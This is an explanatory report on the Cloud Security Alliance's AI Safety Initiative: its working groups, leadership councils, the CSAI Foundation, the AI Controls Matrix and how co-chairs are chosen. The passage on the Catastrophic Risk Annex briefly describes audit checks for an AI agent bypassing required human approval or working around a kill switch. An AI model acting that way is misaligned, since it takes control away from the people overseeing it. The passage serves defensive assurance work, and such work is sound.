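# The working groups of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative

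## What is the AI Safety Initiative, and who oversees it?

The AI Safety Initiative is a programme of research, training and certification on the security and safety of artificial intelligence. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit membership organisation, launched it on 12 December 2023 with four working groups. These are standing groups of volunteers who write and review publications with help from CSA staff. Since March 2026, a separate charity, the CSAI Foundation, has taken over much of the programme outside the working groups.

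The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) was founded in 2009 and began with guidance on cloud computing. It now publishes free research, runs professional certificates and conferences, and maintains two catalogues of security measures: the Cloud Controls Matrix for cloud services and, since 2025, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) for AI systems. The AICM had 243 controls in 18 domains in its July 2025 release and 247 in version 1.1 of June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a CSA programme with a public registry of providers' security assessments, uses both catalogues. In *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, CSA's co-founder and chief executive, Jim Reavis (2026), claimed in April 2026 that CSA had more than 1,000 research publications, 250,000 individual members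 and 500 corporate members, and over 12,000 STAR certifications. A month later, CSA's *AI Safety Initiative* home page listed just over 3,400 assessments, so either the two figures measure different things or the page was out of date.

### The launch in December 2023

CSA started the initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) did not specify in its press release what money or staff each company had promised. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, offered the company's expertise, and security executives at Google Cloud and OpenAI made statements of support.

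The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was more loosely involved. CSA counted CISA's experts as part of a coalition from governments, universities and industry, and the agency's director at the time, Jen Easterly, endorsed the project. CSA did not describe a supervisory role for the agency.

The initiative's stated aim was to write and openly share guidelines for AI safety and security, starting with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). CSA wanted to give customers of any size the tools and templates to deploy AI in a "safe, ethical, and compliant manner", and to add industry standards that could move faster than regulation. From the start, it also planned to offer credentials for professionals and certification for organisations. CSA said it was structuring its safeguards to help prepare for much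 more powerful systems.

Four groups had already begun to meet: AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance and Compliance, AI Controls, and AI Organizational Responsibilities. CSA said the initiative had more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its history. It gave this figure without breaking it down by group or explaining what qualified someone as a participant, so the figure is better evidence of interest than of how many people were drafting documents.

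### The councils and the ambassadors

The Executive Leadership Council is the initiative's senior body. CSA describes the council's job as creating a "north star" for AI best practices and leading the initiative's strategic direction, and on the same page also calls its members the Executive Committee. CSA's description includes no power to approve or block a working group's publications, and no rules on appointments, terms or votes. Caleb Sima, a security entrepreneur, sits on the council as chair of the initiative. CSA's *Board and Executive Management* page still listed him as chair in July 2026.

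In late May 2026 CSA listed twelve members. All five launch partners had someone there:

- Jason Clinton of Anthropic
- Nick Hamilton of OpenAI
- Yonatan Zunger of Microsoft
- Anish Karmarkar of Amazon Web Services
- Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Phil Venables of Google Cloud

Sima, Christine Lai of CISA, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security and Nicolas Chaillan of the company AskSage also had seats. Kathleen Moriarty and Vitaliy Panych appeared without affiliations. The other nine people listed were observers. Six were CSA executives or staff, including Reavis, and two of the other three, Alan Boehme and Paul Kurtz, were on CSA's board in July.

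At least one of these affiliations was out of date. In a press release two months earlier, on 23 March, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had introduced Venables as a venture partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures and a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud. The entry for Kurtz was inconsistent, since his title placed him at Splunk but the biography below it described him as running TruSTAR. For the remaining members, the list is the only evidence, so it is best cited as "listed in May 2026" rather than as a current roster.

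The Corporate Member Leadership Council has the broadest stated powers. It oversees CSA's AI activities, works with the Executive Committee on strategy and helps promote the initiative, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council*, which was still online in November 2026. Oversight and promotion can conflict, and CSA does not explain what the council can do if it objects to something. It is also unclear who gets a seat. CSA describes the council as open to all its corporate members, but CSA's *Become an AI Safety Ambassador* lists a seat as a benefit of two paid tiers.

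The upper tier, Premier AI Safety Ambassador, is for companies that are already corporate members of CSA and pay to join. CSA asks ambassadors to promote responsible AI practice inside their organisations. In return, they get speaking slots at some CSA events, promotion of their blog posts and videos, and their logo and company description in CSA's AI research publications. Apart from the council seat, CSA gives them no formal authority over the work. Individuals can sign up free as supporters and receive updates and a badge.

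According to CSA, the Non-Profit Leadership Council's role is to oversee the initiative's activities "with a broader perspective from external entities". In June 2025, the co-chairs listed on CSA's *AI Safety Initiative Non-Profit Leadership Council* page were Tima Soni, head of cybersecurity at UNICC, the United Nations' computing centre, and Mark Orsi, chief executive of the Global Resilience Federation. Soni was also on CSA's board of directors in July 2026, which makes the council somewhat less external than the description suggests.

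### The CSAI Foundation

CSA launched the CSAI Foundation on 23 March 2026 at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event in San Francisco, and called it the "next evolution" of the AI Safety Initiative. The foundation is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, so it can take tax-deductible donations as well as grants. Three days before the launch, Reavis (2026) argued in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* that AI agents, which act on their own, had made written guidance insufficient, and that CSA needed to start operating the systems through which people could come to trust these agents. The "agentic control plane" in the foundation's mission is the layer that governs an agent's identity, permissions and behaviour while it runs.

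The foundation began with six programmes:

- The AI Risk Observatory monitors how agents behave in real use and collects information on threats.
- Agentic Best Practices covers the design and control of agents, including what an agent may do and who authorises it.
- Education, Credentialing & Awareness expands CSA's Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate, with new tracks for executives, security practitioners and high-school students.
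- CxOtrust for Agentic AI runs briefings and private roundtables for security chiefs and other executives.
- Global Assurance & Trust extends STAR to AI systems, using the AICM together with existing standards such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI.
- Future Forward Initiatives holds the experimental work, such as a live environment where agents interact and a certification for agents themselves.

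The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced a seventh, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, on 3 August 2026. It covers how organisations contain and recover from failures of AI agents, whether or not an attacker caused them.

In April, Reavis wrote that the foundation had registered as a CVE Numbering Authority, a body that may assign official identifiers to software flaws, and could now issue them for AI-specific vulnerabilities. But the press release of the same day, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), attributes the authorisation to CSA and gives its initial scope as flaws in CSA's own software tools.

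Part of the money comes from sponsors called Vanguard members. As of August 2026, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026), there were four Vanguard members, made up of those three security companies and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that had also supported the foundation's launch. Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products, is also lead founding partner of the resilience centre, and CSA expects it to help guide the centre's research and governance. Qualys, which sells cyber risk management, collaborated on a paper about managing vulnerabilities that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released for open peer review, when anyone may comment on a draft. CSA calls the centre vendor-neutral, which may turn out to be fair, but the sponsors have a commercial interest in the subjects they are helping to write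 about.

The foundation has an Executive Advisory Committee, which Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page described in November 2026 as a cross-industry body drawn from frontier AI labs, cloud providers, government and independent experts. Its make-up is very close to that of the older Executive Leadership Council, so it looks like a successor, though CSA has not said that one replaced the other. The resilience centre also has a committee called the Executive Advisory Committee. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Resilience Center of Excellence* page, its members are working security, information and data chiefs, along with risk leaders, and they have more definite powers than the foundation's committee, as they shape the centre's roadmap and decide what it builds first.

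CSA has published nothing that gives the foundation authority over the working groups, or that says whether it can set their agendas, appoint their leaders or approve what they write. The published evidence about their relationship is mixed. In July 2026, CSA described the AI working groups as hosted by CSA itself, and the foundation as an independent organisation that CSA had established. By November, though, the web address of one AI working group opened CSA's *CSAI Foundation* page, which also included the initiative's ambassadors and Non-Profit Leadership Council. Reavis has called the foundation the "501(c)3 arm" of CSA, which is hard to reconcile with its being independent. Most likely, CSA's management still runs the groups and the foundation influences them through its programmes and funding, but this is an inference that no charter or published agreement confirms.

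### What "safety" means here

CSA mostly uses "safety" to mean security, governance and assurance for organisations that build or use AI, which is close to its older work on the cloud. (Assurance means evidence, usually from an assessment or audit, that the controls an organisation claims to have are in place and working.) In AI research, the word often refers to whether a model will pursue the goals its developers intended, or to the danger that very capable systems escape human control. By September 2026 CSA was presenting a single AI Safety Working Group, and the recent publications on Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* page reflect its emphasis on security. One evaluates a tool that tests AI agents by attacking them, another models threats to the pipelines that companies use to build and run machine-learning systems, and a third is about secure agent design. The group's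 stated scope also includes ethics and societal impact, but most of this work is best suited to security teams.

The exception is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a project under Future Forward Initiatives. Coefficient Giving funds it and is listed as its founding benefactor on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page. CSA announced the project on 29 April 2026 and scheduled it to run from June 2026 to December 2027. It covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other harms that would be irreversible and society-wide.

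The project will follow CSA's usual method of picking out the AICM controls that bear on catastrophic risk, writing new ones where there are gaps, and specifying what evidence an independent assessor should ask for. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives examples of what an assessor might check, including whether an agent can bypass a required human approval and whether a kill switch and rollback still work under pressure. An expert group from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security will write and stress-test the controls, and pilot audits of real organisations are due in 2027. Members of the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee and other qualified experts may join the group. Two CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the project.

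Whether an audit can reveal much about risks of this kind depends on how the controls are worded, and THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* pointed out that CSA's April announcement included no controls. A kill switch test is easy enough to specify for the systems companies run now, but it is harder to know what a pass would show about a future system that could work around the switch.

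## What was each of the four working groups set up to do, and what became of it?

AI Technology and Risk followed new AI techniques and their dangers, AI Governance and Compliance worked on policy and auditing, AI Controls wrote a catalogue of safeguards, and AI Organizational Responsibilities tried to settle who inside a company should do what. By autumn 2026, a single AI Safety Working Group had replaced three of the four groups, and a group on compliance automation had taken over the catalogue. CSA does not appear to have announced or explained the change, so the account of how it happened relies on dated copies of CSA's web pages.

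*Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort* (Mackie, 2023) described the initiative at its launch as a "coalition of working groups", and the groups' meetings began before the launch. The Cloud Security Alliance scheduled an AI Technology and Risk call for 30 October 2023 and started fortnightly AI Governance and Compliance calls on 16 November. AI Organizational Responsibilities began its own on 20 November, three weeks before the launch.

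### Charters and mission statements

A charter is a working group's formal founding document and goes into more detail than a mission statement, which is a short description on the group's web page. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Controls Catalog WG 2026 Charter* (2026), written for a neighbouring group, sets out a mission, scope, responsibilities, goals, objectives and operating procedures. A mission statement gives only the aim, so it is weak evidence of what a group promised to deliver.

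AI Controls is the only one of the four groups whose charter is known to be available as a separate document. CSA released the *AI Controls Framework Working Group Charter 2024* on 21 March 2024, but the summary on its download page seems to belong to another group. It describes a group that stays "abreast of the latest technological advancements in AI" and forecasts risks, which is almost word for word the mission of AI Technology and Risk. By early 2025 the AI Controls page gave a different purpose, defining control objectives. CSA may have pasted in the wrong text, or the group's mission may have changed during 2024. Either way, the summary is a poor source for what AI Controls was meant to do. For the other three groups, the mission statements are the best evidence.

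### AI Technology and Risk

In April 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Technology and Risk* page described a technical committee that would keep up with advances in AI and identify, understand and forecast the risks, threats and vulnerabilities they brought. CSA wanted it to be both a "knowledge hub" and a "proactive risk management entity". The second phrase overstates the role of a group of volunteers who write papers, since the organisation that runs a system is responsible for managing its risks.

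The group's main publication is Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Model Risk Management Framework* (2024), released on 23 July 2024. The attribution is secure: CSA credits the group in its description of the paper, and in the press release the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) identified one of the lead authors, Vani Mittal, as a member. "Model risk management" is a term from finance, where it means managing the risks of quantitative models. The paper applies it to AI models and builds the framework on four components:

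- A model card describes what a model is for, what data went into training it, how well it performs and where its limits are.
- A data sheet describes the training dataset, including how its creators put it together and what biases it may have.
- A risk card lists the main risks of the model, any problems that developers have already seen, and the current or planned fixes.
- Scenario planning works through hypothetical cases where the model fails or someone misuses it.

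The components inform one another. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts loan defaults. If the training data contained too few high-risk borrowers, the data sheet should show it. The risk card could then list underestimated defaults as a risk, and a planning exercise could test how the lender would fare in a recession. The results would go back into the risk assessment. The paper also recommends more ordinary management, such as an inventory of every model in use, formal approval before deployment, and monitoring afterwards.

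All of this depends on what a developer discloses. The paper acknowledges that far less information is usually available for proprietary models than for open-source ones, which is a limitation for the many companies that rent a model from a large lab.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, in early 2025 the group was working on a follow-up about model cards and data sheets, and on a paper about autonomous agents. The agents paper may have become *Secure Agentic System Design*, which was open for public comment until 15 May 2025.

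### AI Governance and Compliance

The AI Governance & Compliance group had the most ambitious mission of the four. In April 2025, CSA wrote on the group's web page that it aspired to be "the industry's cornerstone" for AI governance and compliance standards. The group also aimed to shape policy, influence legislation and create benchmarks.

Its best-known paper is more modest and probably more useful. *AI Risk Management: Thinking Beyond Regulatory Boundaries* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024), released on 14 November 2024, is a guide to auditing AI systems. It covers a system's development, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, and includes sample questions for auditors. It also covers governance, applicable laws and standards, outside suppliers and infrastructure, and introduces the differences between responsibility, accountability and liability. The group wrote it as a follow-up to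 an earlier paper, *AI Resilience: A Revolutionary Benchmarking Model for AI Safety*.

A conventional compliance audit checks a system against a list of requirements. Ryan Gifford, the CSA research analyst who helped lead the group, wanted auditors to go "beyond simply ticking checkboxes", and the paper emphasises their curiosity, critical thinking and ability to spot unintended behaviour. This makes sense for a technology that changes faster than checklists can be updated, but two auditors who rely on their own judgement may reach different conclusions about the same system.

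CSA's announcement did not mention any law or policy that the group had influenced, so on this evidence its contribution was to audit practice.

### AI Controls

The group's goal was to define a framework of control objectives for organisations that develop, manage or use AI, with a focus on generative AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls* page in early 2025. A control objective states what a safeguard, or control, should achieve, for example that only authorised staff can alter a model. The framework would centre on cybersecurity and cover safety, privacy, transparency, accountability and explainability only "as far as they relate to cybersecurity". That condition would seem to exclude cases where a model treats some customers unfairly without any breach of security.

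The result was the AICM. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, announced it on 10 July 2025. He is CSA's chief technology officer and was one of the group's two staff leaders. The matrix extends CSA's older catalogue for cloud services, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) classifies each of its objectives in five ways:

- the type of control
- who is responsible for it
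- which part of the system's architecture it applies to
- which stage of a language model's life it applies to
- which category of threat it addresses

Responsibility is more complicated for AI than for most software because several companies may stand between the model and its user. CSA therefore distinguishes five roles: the provider of the model, the provider of the platform that connects models to a company's systems, the provider of the finished application, the customer, and the cloud company that provides the underlying infrastructure. Each role has its own guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls. Virtualization Review summarised CSA's instructions as four steps, in which an organisation decides which AI systems it needs to protect, selects the controls that fit its role, implements them and then assesses them.

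The download also contains the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire that a company can use to assess itself or a supplier. Further documents map the controls to other standards and laws, such as ISO 42001 and the EU's AI Act, so a company can see where work already done for one will count towards another.

CSA credits the AICM to "industry experts" and now lists it under the compliance automation group, so its link to AI Controls isn't obvious. The strongest evidence for the link is that when CSA put the draft out for comment, it described the matrix as a framework of control objectives to support organisations, the same phrase the AI Controls group used for its own goal.

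The *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* preceded the AICM and was probably groundwork for its threat categories. It was open for comment until 19 April 2024, and CSA later featured it on the group's page.

### AI Organizational Responsibilities

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* page, the group was to define roles and responsibilities within security teams as AI changed their work. It was to identify new tasks and knowledge for particular sub-teams, such as those that secure a company's products or those that detect and respond to attacks.

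The group wrote a series of three papers that cover much more than the work of security teams. CSA released *Core Security Responsibilities* on 5 May 2024, and *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) describes it as a blueprint for companies that develop or deploy AI. The paper covers data security, model security and vulnerability management, with technical detail on matters such as securing software containers and rolling back a faulty model (Huang and Huang, *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, 2024).

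For each responsibility, Huang and Huang give criteria for measuring it, ways to implement and monitor it, and a RACI chart, which shows which roles are responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The roles come from across the company, including management, compliance and operations.

They also adapt cloud computing's shared responsibility model, which divides security work between a provider and its customer. Their version has three layers: the AI platform, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. The customer's share of the work depends on what it buys. A company that subscribes to a finished AI service mostly has to configure it properly. A company that rents only the computing infrastructure has to secure the whole stack, including the model and the training data.

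The second paper, *Governance, Risk Management, Compliance, and Cultural Aspects*, came out on 22 October 2024. It covers risk management, governance and compliance, safety culture and training, and the prevention of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that the company has not approved (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024). The third and last paper, *AI Organizational Responsibilities: AI Tools and Applications*, came out on 28 January 2025 and turned from policy to putting AI into practice (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

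### Where the remits overlapped

The groups' work overlapped most clearly on risk management. AI Technology and Risk published a framework for it, AI Governance and Compliance put it in the title of its auditing guide, and AI Organizational Responsibilities organized a quarter of its second paper around it. Their work on compliance overlapped almost as much. The risk framework recommends checking models against data protection law and ISO standards before approving them, the responsibilities series has a section on governance and compliance, and the AICM comes with its own auditing guidelines.

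CSA did make some effort to divide the work. When it released the risk framework in July 2024, it said the paper covered concepts and methods, and it referred readers to *Core Security Responsibilities* for roles and ownership. The division is sensible, but a reader who found only one of the papers could easily mistake it for CSA's full advice.

The groups also shared people, as the lists of leaders show:

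| Group | CSA staff | Co-chairs | Date of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology and Risk | Josh Buker | Mark Yanalitis, Chris Kirschke | April 2025 |
| AI Governance and Compliance | Ryan Gifford | MJ Schwenger, Dan Stocker, Chantal Spleiss | April 2025 |
| AI Controls | Marina Bregkou, Daniele Catteddu | Marco Capotondi, Siah Burke, Ken Huang, Alessandro Greco | Early 2025 |
| AI Organizational Responsibilities | Alex Kaluza, Sean Heide | None | April 2025 |

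Ken Huang, who runs the AI consultancy DistributedApps.ai, co-chaired both AI Controls and AI Organizational Responsibilities. CSA quoted him as a co-chair of the latter in October 2024, and his biography still listed both positions in early 2025. The empty cell in the table is therefore either a gap in CSA's records or a sign that he had stepped down by April 2025.

Chris Kirschke, a security officer at the supermarket company Albertsons, may also have led two groups. *Core Security Responsibilities* lists him, Huang, Sean Wright and Nick Hamilton under the heading "Contributors/Co-Chairs", so it is unclear which of them were co-chairs. Hamilton is presumably the OpenAI representative on the initiative's Executive Leadership Council. Schwenger and Spleiss, from AI Governance and Compliance, were among the paper's reviewers.

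In April 2025 the pages of AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance and Compliance, and AI Organizational Responsibilities all displayed the same four drafts for public comment, including a general paper on privileged access in the cloud. CSA was evidently showing the same list across its site, so a draft's appearance on a group's page does not mean that the group wrote it or that the groups' work overlapped.

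### From four groups to two

All four groups still had separate pages in early 2025. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance still advertised AI Technology and Risk as a separate group, with the same two co-chairs and calls every two weeks until 29 September. AI Governance and Compliance had calls scheduled until 30 October.

The first sign of a merger is that by December 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) had filed the risk management framework under "Working Group: AI Safety", although the description beneath still credited AI Technology and Risk. *Core Security Responsibilities* had the same new label by January 2026. This suggests that CSA combined the groups, or at least began to present them as one, between August and December 2025. The label on an older paper is therefore not a reliable guide to who wrote it.

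At the beginning of June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance still referred to its "four AI working groups" on the initiative's home page, but listed only AI Safety and AI Controls there. On 27 October, the old web address of the AI Organizational Responsibilities group led to the Alliance's *Research Working Groups* page, with a notice that the group was "currently inactive". By November, the AI Controls address led to the Compliance Automation Revolution group.

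In autumn 2026 the AI Safety Working Group had six co-chairs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Three of them, Huang, Kirschke and Spleiss, had each led one of the original groups. The other three, Roupe Sahans, Abdul Sattar and Dan Tisher, do not appear in the lists from early 2025. Yanalitis, Schwenger and Stocker were no longer listed. The two staff members were Buker and Gifford, the analysts from the AI Technology and Risk and AI Governance and Compliance groups. Huang's biography was out of date and still described him as co-chair of AI Organizational Responsibilities and AI Controls.

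The merged group seems to have inherited its purpose from the initiative as a whole. In April 2024 CSA already had a general working group page for the AI Safety Initiative, which set out the initiative's promises and opened with a quotation from Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security. The AI Safety Working Group's page has the same quotation and makes much the same promises. It leaves out the original groups' more specific aims, such as influencing legislation or working out how AI changes the jobs in a security team. The remit is broad enough that volunteers can still take up these subjects, but CSA no longer commits the group to them.

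The Compliance Automation Revolution has a different origin. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 29 April 2025 as a coalition to make compliance cheaper and more useful. Its founding partners included Google, Oracle, Salesforce and Deloitte Italy, along with Vanta and Anecdotes, which sell compliance software, and Coalfire and Schellman, which carry out security assessments. The coalition planned to work on four things:

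- collecting evidence of compliance automatically and sharing it in a form that machines can read
- building compliance checks into software from the start of development
- aligning overlapping regulations into one reusable set of controls
- measuring risk, and how well controls work, with standard metrics

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s *Compliance Automation Revolution Working Group* page listed the group's leaders as Catteddu and Eleftherios Skoutaris, who is responsible for CSA's governance and compliance products in Europe.

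We can only guess why CSA reorganised the groups. The most plausible explanation for the merger is that the same volunteers were writing about the same risks, which made three sets of fortnightly calls hard to justify. The move of AI Controls looks more like an effort to consolidate CSA's catalogues. By November 2026, CSA was also redirecting visitors from the Cloud Controls Matrix group's old address to the compliance automation group. There had been overlap here too. In late 2025, CSA's *Security Controls Catalog* page described a group that would write control objectives for cloud services, AI and connected devices, and Catteddu was one of its leaders as well.

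After the move, AI could become one more item on a long compliance agenda. CSA's short description of the automation group mentions cloud security but not AI. So far the group shows little sign of neglecting AI, as its three latest publications, in November 2026, were all companion documents to version 1.1 of the AICM.

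## Who can join a working group, and what do its co-chairs do?

Anyone can join a CSA working group, and each volunteer decides how much to do. Co-chairs, also volunteers, set a group's direction and lead its meetings with help from a research analyst employed by CSA. CSA has published very little about how it picks co-chairs for the AI groups, so most of the evidence comes from its other groups.

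In early 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance told people interested in its AI Technology and Risk working group that they needed no experience and could just listen in on a call. They could also spend 15 minutes reviewing a nearly finished paper, or help write one from start to finish. The AI groups had been open from the beginning. In October 2023, *IMPORTANT! Launch of CSA's AI Working Groups* (Heide, 2023) invited people to join "one group or all". The Cloud Security Alliance has also offered established leaders in generative AI and cloud security an "active seat at the table" in any AI group, though nobody needed an invitation to join.

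### How the work was organised

On its fortnightly call of 20 December 2023, the AI Technology and Risk working group debated how to sort AI risks into categories that cover every risk without overlapping, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *2023-12-20 AI Tech & Risk Meeting Minutes* (2023). Members agreed to continue in a shared spreadsheet that allowed comments and suggestions but no direct edits, so that the group could track contributions.

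By spring 2024 the group had split into three "crews", each writing one paper. *2024-04-24 AI Tech & Risk Meeting Minutes* (Buker, 2024) lists their subjects as authorisation in systems built on language models, the AI Model Risk Management Framework, and the use of AI in offensive security (attacking systems to find their weaknesses). In February, Josh Buker, the group's research analyst, had asked anyone who wanted to write for or lead a crew to fill in a form (*2024-02-28 AI Tech & Risk Meeting Minutes*, Buker, 2024). Two weeks later, he reported that one crew still needed two leads, and that the crew writing the risk management framework needed either contact details for its prospective lead or a replacement (*2024-03-13 AI Tech & Risk Meeting Minutes*, Buker, 2024). CSA published the framework paper four months later.

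Each crew had its own channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Buker posted minutes and recordings on Circle, CSA's online forum, and everyone who joined the group automatically had access to the minutes folder, according to *2024-01-03 AI Tech & Risk Meeting Minutes* (Buker, 2024). In early 2025 the group was holding separate sessions for its papers on autonomous agents and on model cards, with a shared draft or brainstorming document for each. CSA invited every member to both and asked those who weren't interested to decline. The sessions were for coordination, and contributors did most of the writing between calls.

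AI Controls had a heavier timetable. In March 2025 it was working on four tasks in parallel, each with a weekly call, plus a fortnightly call for the whole group. The replies to *Call for Volunteers* (Rempe, 2025) show what joining involved. Marina Bregkou, the research analyst, asked volunteers to choose a task, added them to the mailing list and the Slack channel, and urged them to join Circle, which they needed to open the group's files. A compliance manager at Intuit asked whether the group was full because he couldn't type his name into the sign-up sheet, which was in comment mode. The group wasn't full, and after a few more messages he joined the task on auditing.

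Open membership was less useful to people whose time zones made the calls hard to attend. A volunteer in Wellington, New Zealand, complained in December 2023 that they had already raised the problem several times. Sean Heide of CSA replied that the co-chairs could count the people affected and consider a second meeting or a different time, but he made no promise. The AI Controls call in March 2025 was at 8 a.m. Pacific time, which is 5 a.m. the next day in Wellington. Volunteers could still watch recordings and comment on drafts, though they would have had less influence over decisions the group made on the call.

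### How many members contribute

The Circle forum for AI Technology and Risk had 751 members, probably in 2025. Circle displays the current total beside old posts, including Buker's minutes from February and April 2024, so the number is easy to misdate. It is also a poor measure of how many people were working. When the Intuit manager volunteered for AI Controls, Bregkou noticed that he was already a member and should have been receiving the group's announcements "all this time".

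The credits of a finished paper are better evidence. *Core Security Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang), the first of the AI Organizational Responsibilities papers, lists two lead authors, four "Contributors/Co-Chairs", 47 reviewers and five CSA staff. Ken Huang and Chris Kirschke each appear twice, so the credits name 56 people, 51 of them volunteers. Five volunteers are credited as authors or contributors, and the other 46 only as reviewers.

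51 is about 7% of 751, but this isn't a participation rate, because the two numbers come from different groups and probably different years. The credits also don't show how much each person did, and a reviewer may have spent anywhere from 15 minutes to several evenings on the paper.

CSA gives its most committed volunteers the title of Research Fellow. Candidates must have volunteered for 100 hours and contributed materially to a working group's published work, according to CSA's *Research Fellowship* page. They also need two references, one from CSA's staff and one from elsewhere in the security community. Applicants report their own hours, and the form also asks about speaking at events, writing blog posts and earning CSA certificates. Fellows get a permanent profile on CSA's website and a free attempt at its cloud security exam, and CSA expects another ten hours a year from them.

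### What co-chairs do

CSA's older calls for co-chairs describe both leadership and administrative work. The Cloud Security Alliance (2013) advertised two posts in a group on monitoring cloud services. It wanted people to define the group's vision, represent CSA as experts, run calls, encourage members to take part and help with events. The co-chairs would share these duties and usually take turns at them. The term was one year, and the posts would rotate. In January 2017, *CSA's Mobile Working Group Seeking New Co-Chair* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2017) set one year as the minimum term and included planning the group's publications among the duties. A month later, *Searching for Blockchain Co-Chair* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2017) also listed clerical work, such as writing agendas and distributing minutes.

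*Open "Auditor" Co-chair position for the CCM WG (Call for interest)* (Skoutaris, 2022) gives the fullest description of the co-chair role, in this case for the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) working group. CSA asked for someone with at least seven years' experience in cloud security who had chaired similar groups. The new co-chair would set a work plan each year and either lead the drafting or find an editor who could. Co-chairs also had to keep the group within its charter and warn CSA's executives if the work was at risk, so they were accountable to CSA as well as to the volunteers.

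No comparable job description for the AI groups appears to be public. At the December 2023 meeting, Buker introduced himself as the analyst who would support the co-chairs of AI Technology and Risk. He and Bregkou did much of the administration that CSA had given to co-chairs in 2017. He posted the minutes and looked for crew leads, and she matched volunteers to tasks. This probably left the co-chairs more time for the content of the papers. It also made a group's continuity depend heavily on CSA's staff. Satish Govindappa, one of the three original co-chairs of AI Technology and Risk, was no longer listed by April 2025, while Buker was still the analyst.

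The co-chair role is more than ceremonial. When the Cloud Security Alliance was reviving a group on security services, it planned to confirm the group's co-chairs before revising the charter or forecasting any publications.

### How CSA chooses co-chairs

CSA has chosen co-chairs in different ways. In January 2023, the Quantum-Safe Security group held an election between two candidates. *Candidate information for co-chair elections* (Baron, 2023) included their statements and biographies, and both candidates spoke on a group call. Members then had 24 hours to vote through an online form (Baron, 2023, *Co-chair voting information and instructions*). The Cloud Controls Matrix group also planned to use a voting tool to fill its 2022 co-chair vacancy.

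A year later, in *CCM WG open candidacy for Co-chair (CSC role)* (Skoutaris, 2023), CSA nominated Jon-Michael Brook, who was already filling in as co-chair of the same group, and gave anyone else ten days to come forward. His predecessor had served for five years, so co-chairs could stay much longer than the one-year terms in the older advertisements.

The most direct evidence of how the AI groups choose their co-chairs is the minutes of AI Technology and Risk's December 2023 meeting, which are ambiguous. They describe the three co-chairs as "elected", but also record that one of them thanked "Sean", presumably Heide, for selecting them. Both could be true if CSA's staff chose the candidates and members then voted. CSA's *Research Lifecycle* page says that "appointed leadership" carries out research, but this doesn't settle the question, because CSA also called the Cloud Controls Matrix co-chairs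 "appointed" while putting a vacancy to a vote.

CSA does not appear to have published terms, entry criteria or voting rules specific to AI co-chairs, though they may be in a charter. The criteria for Cloud Controls Matrix co-chairs are in that group's charter, and the *CSA CxO Trust Working Group Charter* (2021) covers who may join that group, its structure and how much members should do. Without such rules for the AI groups, these older procedures are best described as CSA practice in particular groups at particular times.

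### What paid membership adds

Companies pay to become corporate members of CSA, but people don't need to work for a member to join a working group or write for it. Corporate membership has sometimes mattered for leadership. In 2017 CSA preferred a blockchain co-chair who was "employed by a CSA member", and in 2023 anyone who wanted to stand against Brook had to work for a corporate member. There is no evidence of a similar condition in the AI groups.

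Paying the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) mainly buys visibility and access to the corporate council. A volunteer could join the AI Safety Working Group without paying for the Premier AI Safety Ambassador scheme, but this was easy to miss on CSA's website. In September 2026, CSA advertised the scheme directly below its explanation of how to take part in the group, and told companies to contact the sales department if they wanted to "take a seat at the forefront of AI safety best practices".

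### Security vendors and conflicts of interest

Many people who know enough to write security guidance work for companies that sell security, and the guidance can affect what their customers buy. Ken Huang, a co-chair of the AI Safety Working Group, has a consultancy that sells training and advice on generative AI security. His fellow co-chair Kirschke is on the buyers' side in his supermarket job, but he also advises several security startups on product strategy. Outside AI, too, one of the two candidates in the Quantum-Safe Security election worked on post-quantum cryptography at the company PQShield. This doesn't show that anyone slanted a paper, but it gives readers a reason to want to know who the authors work for.

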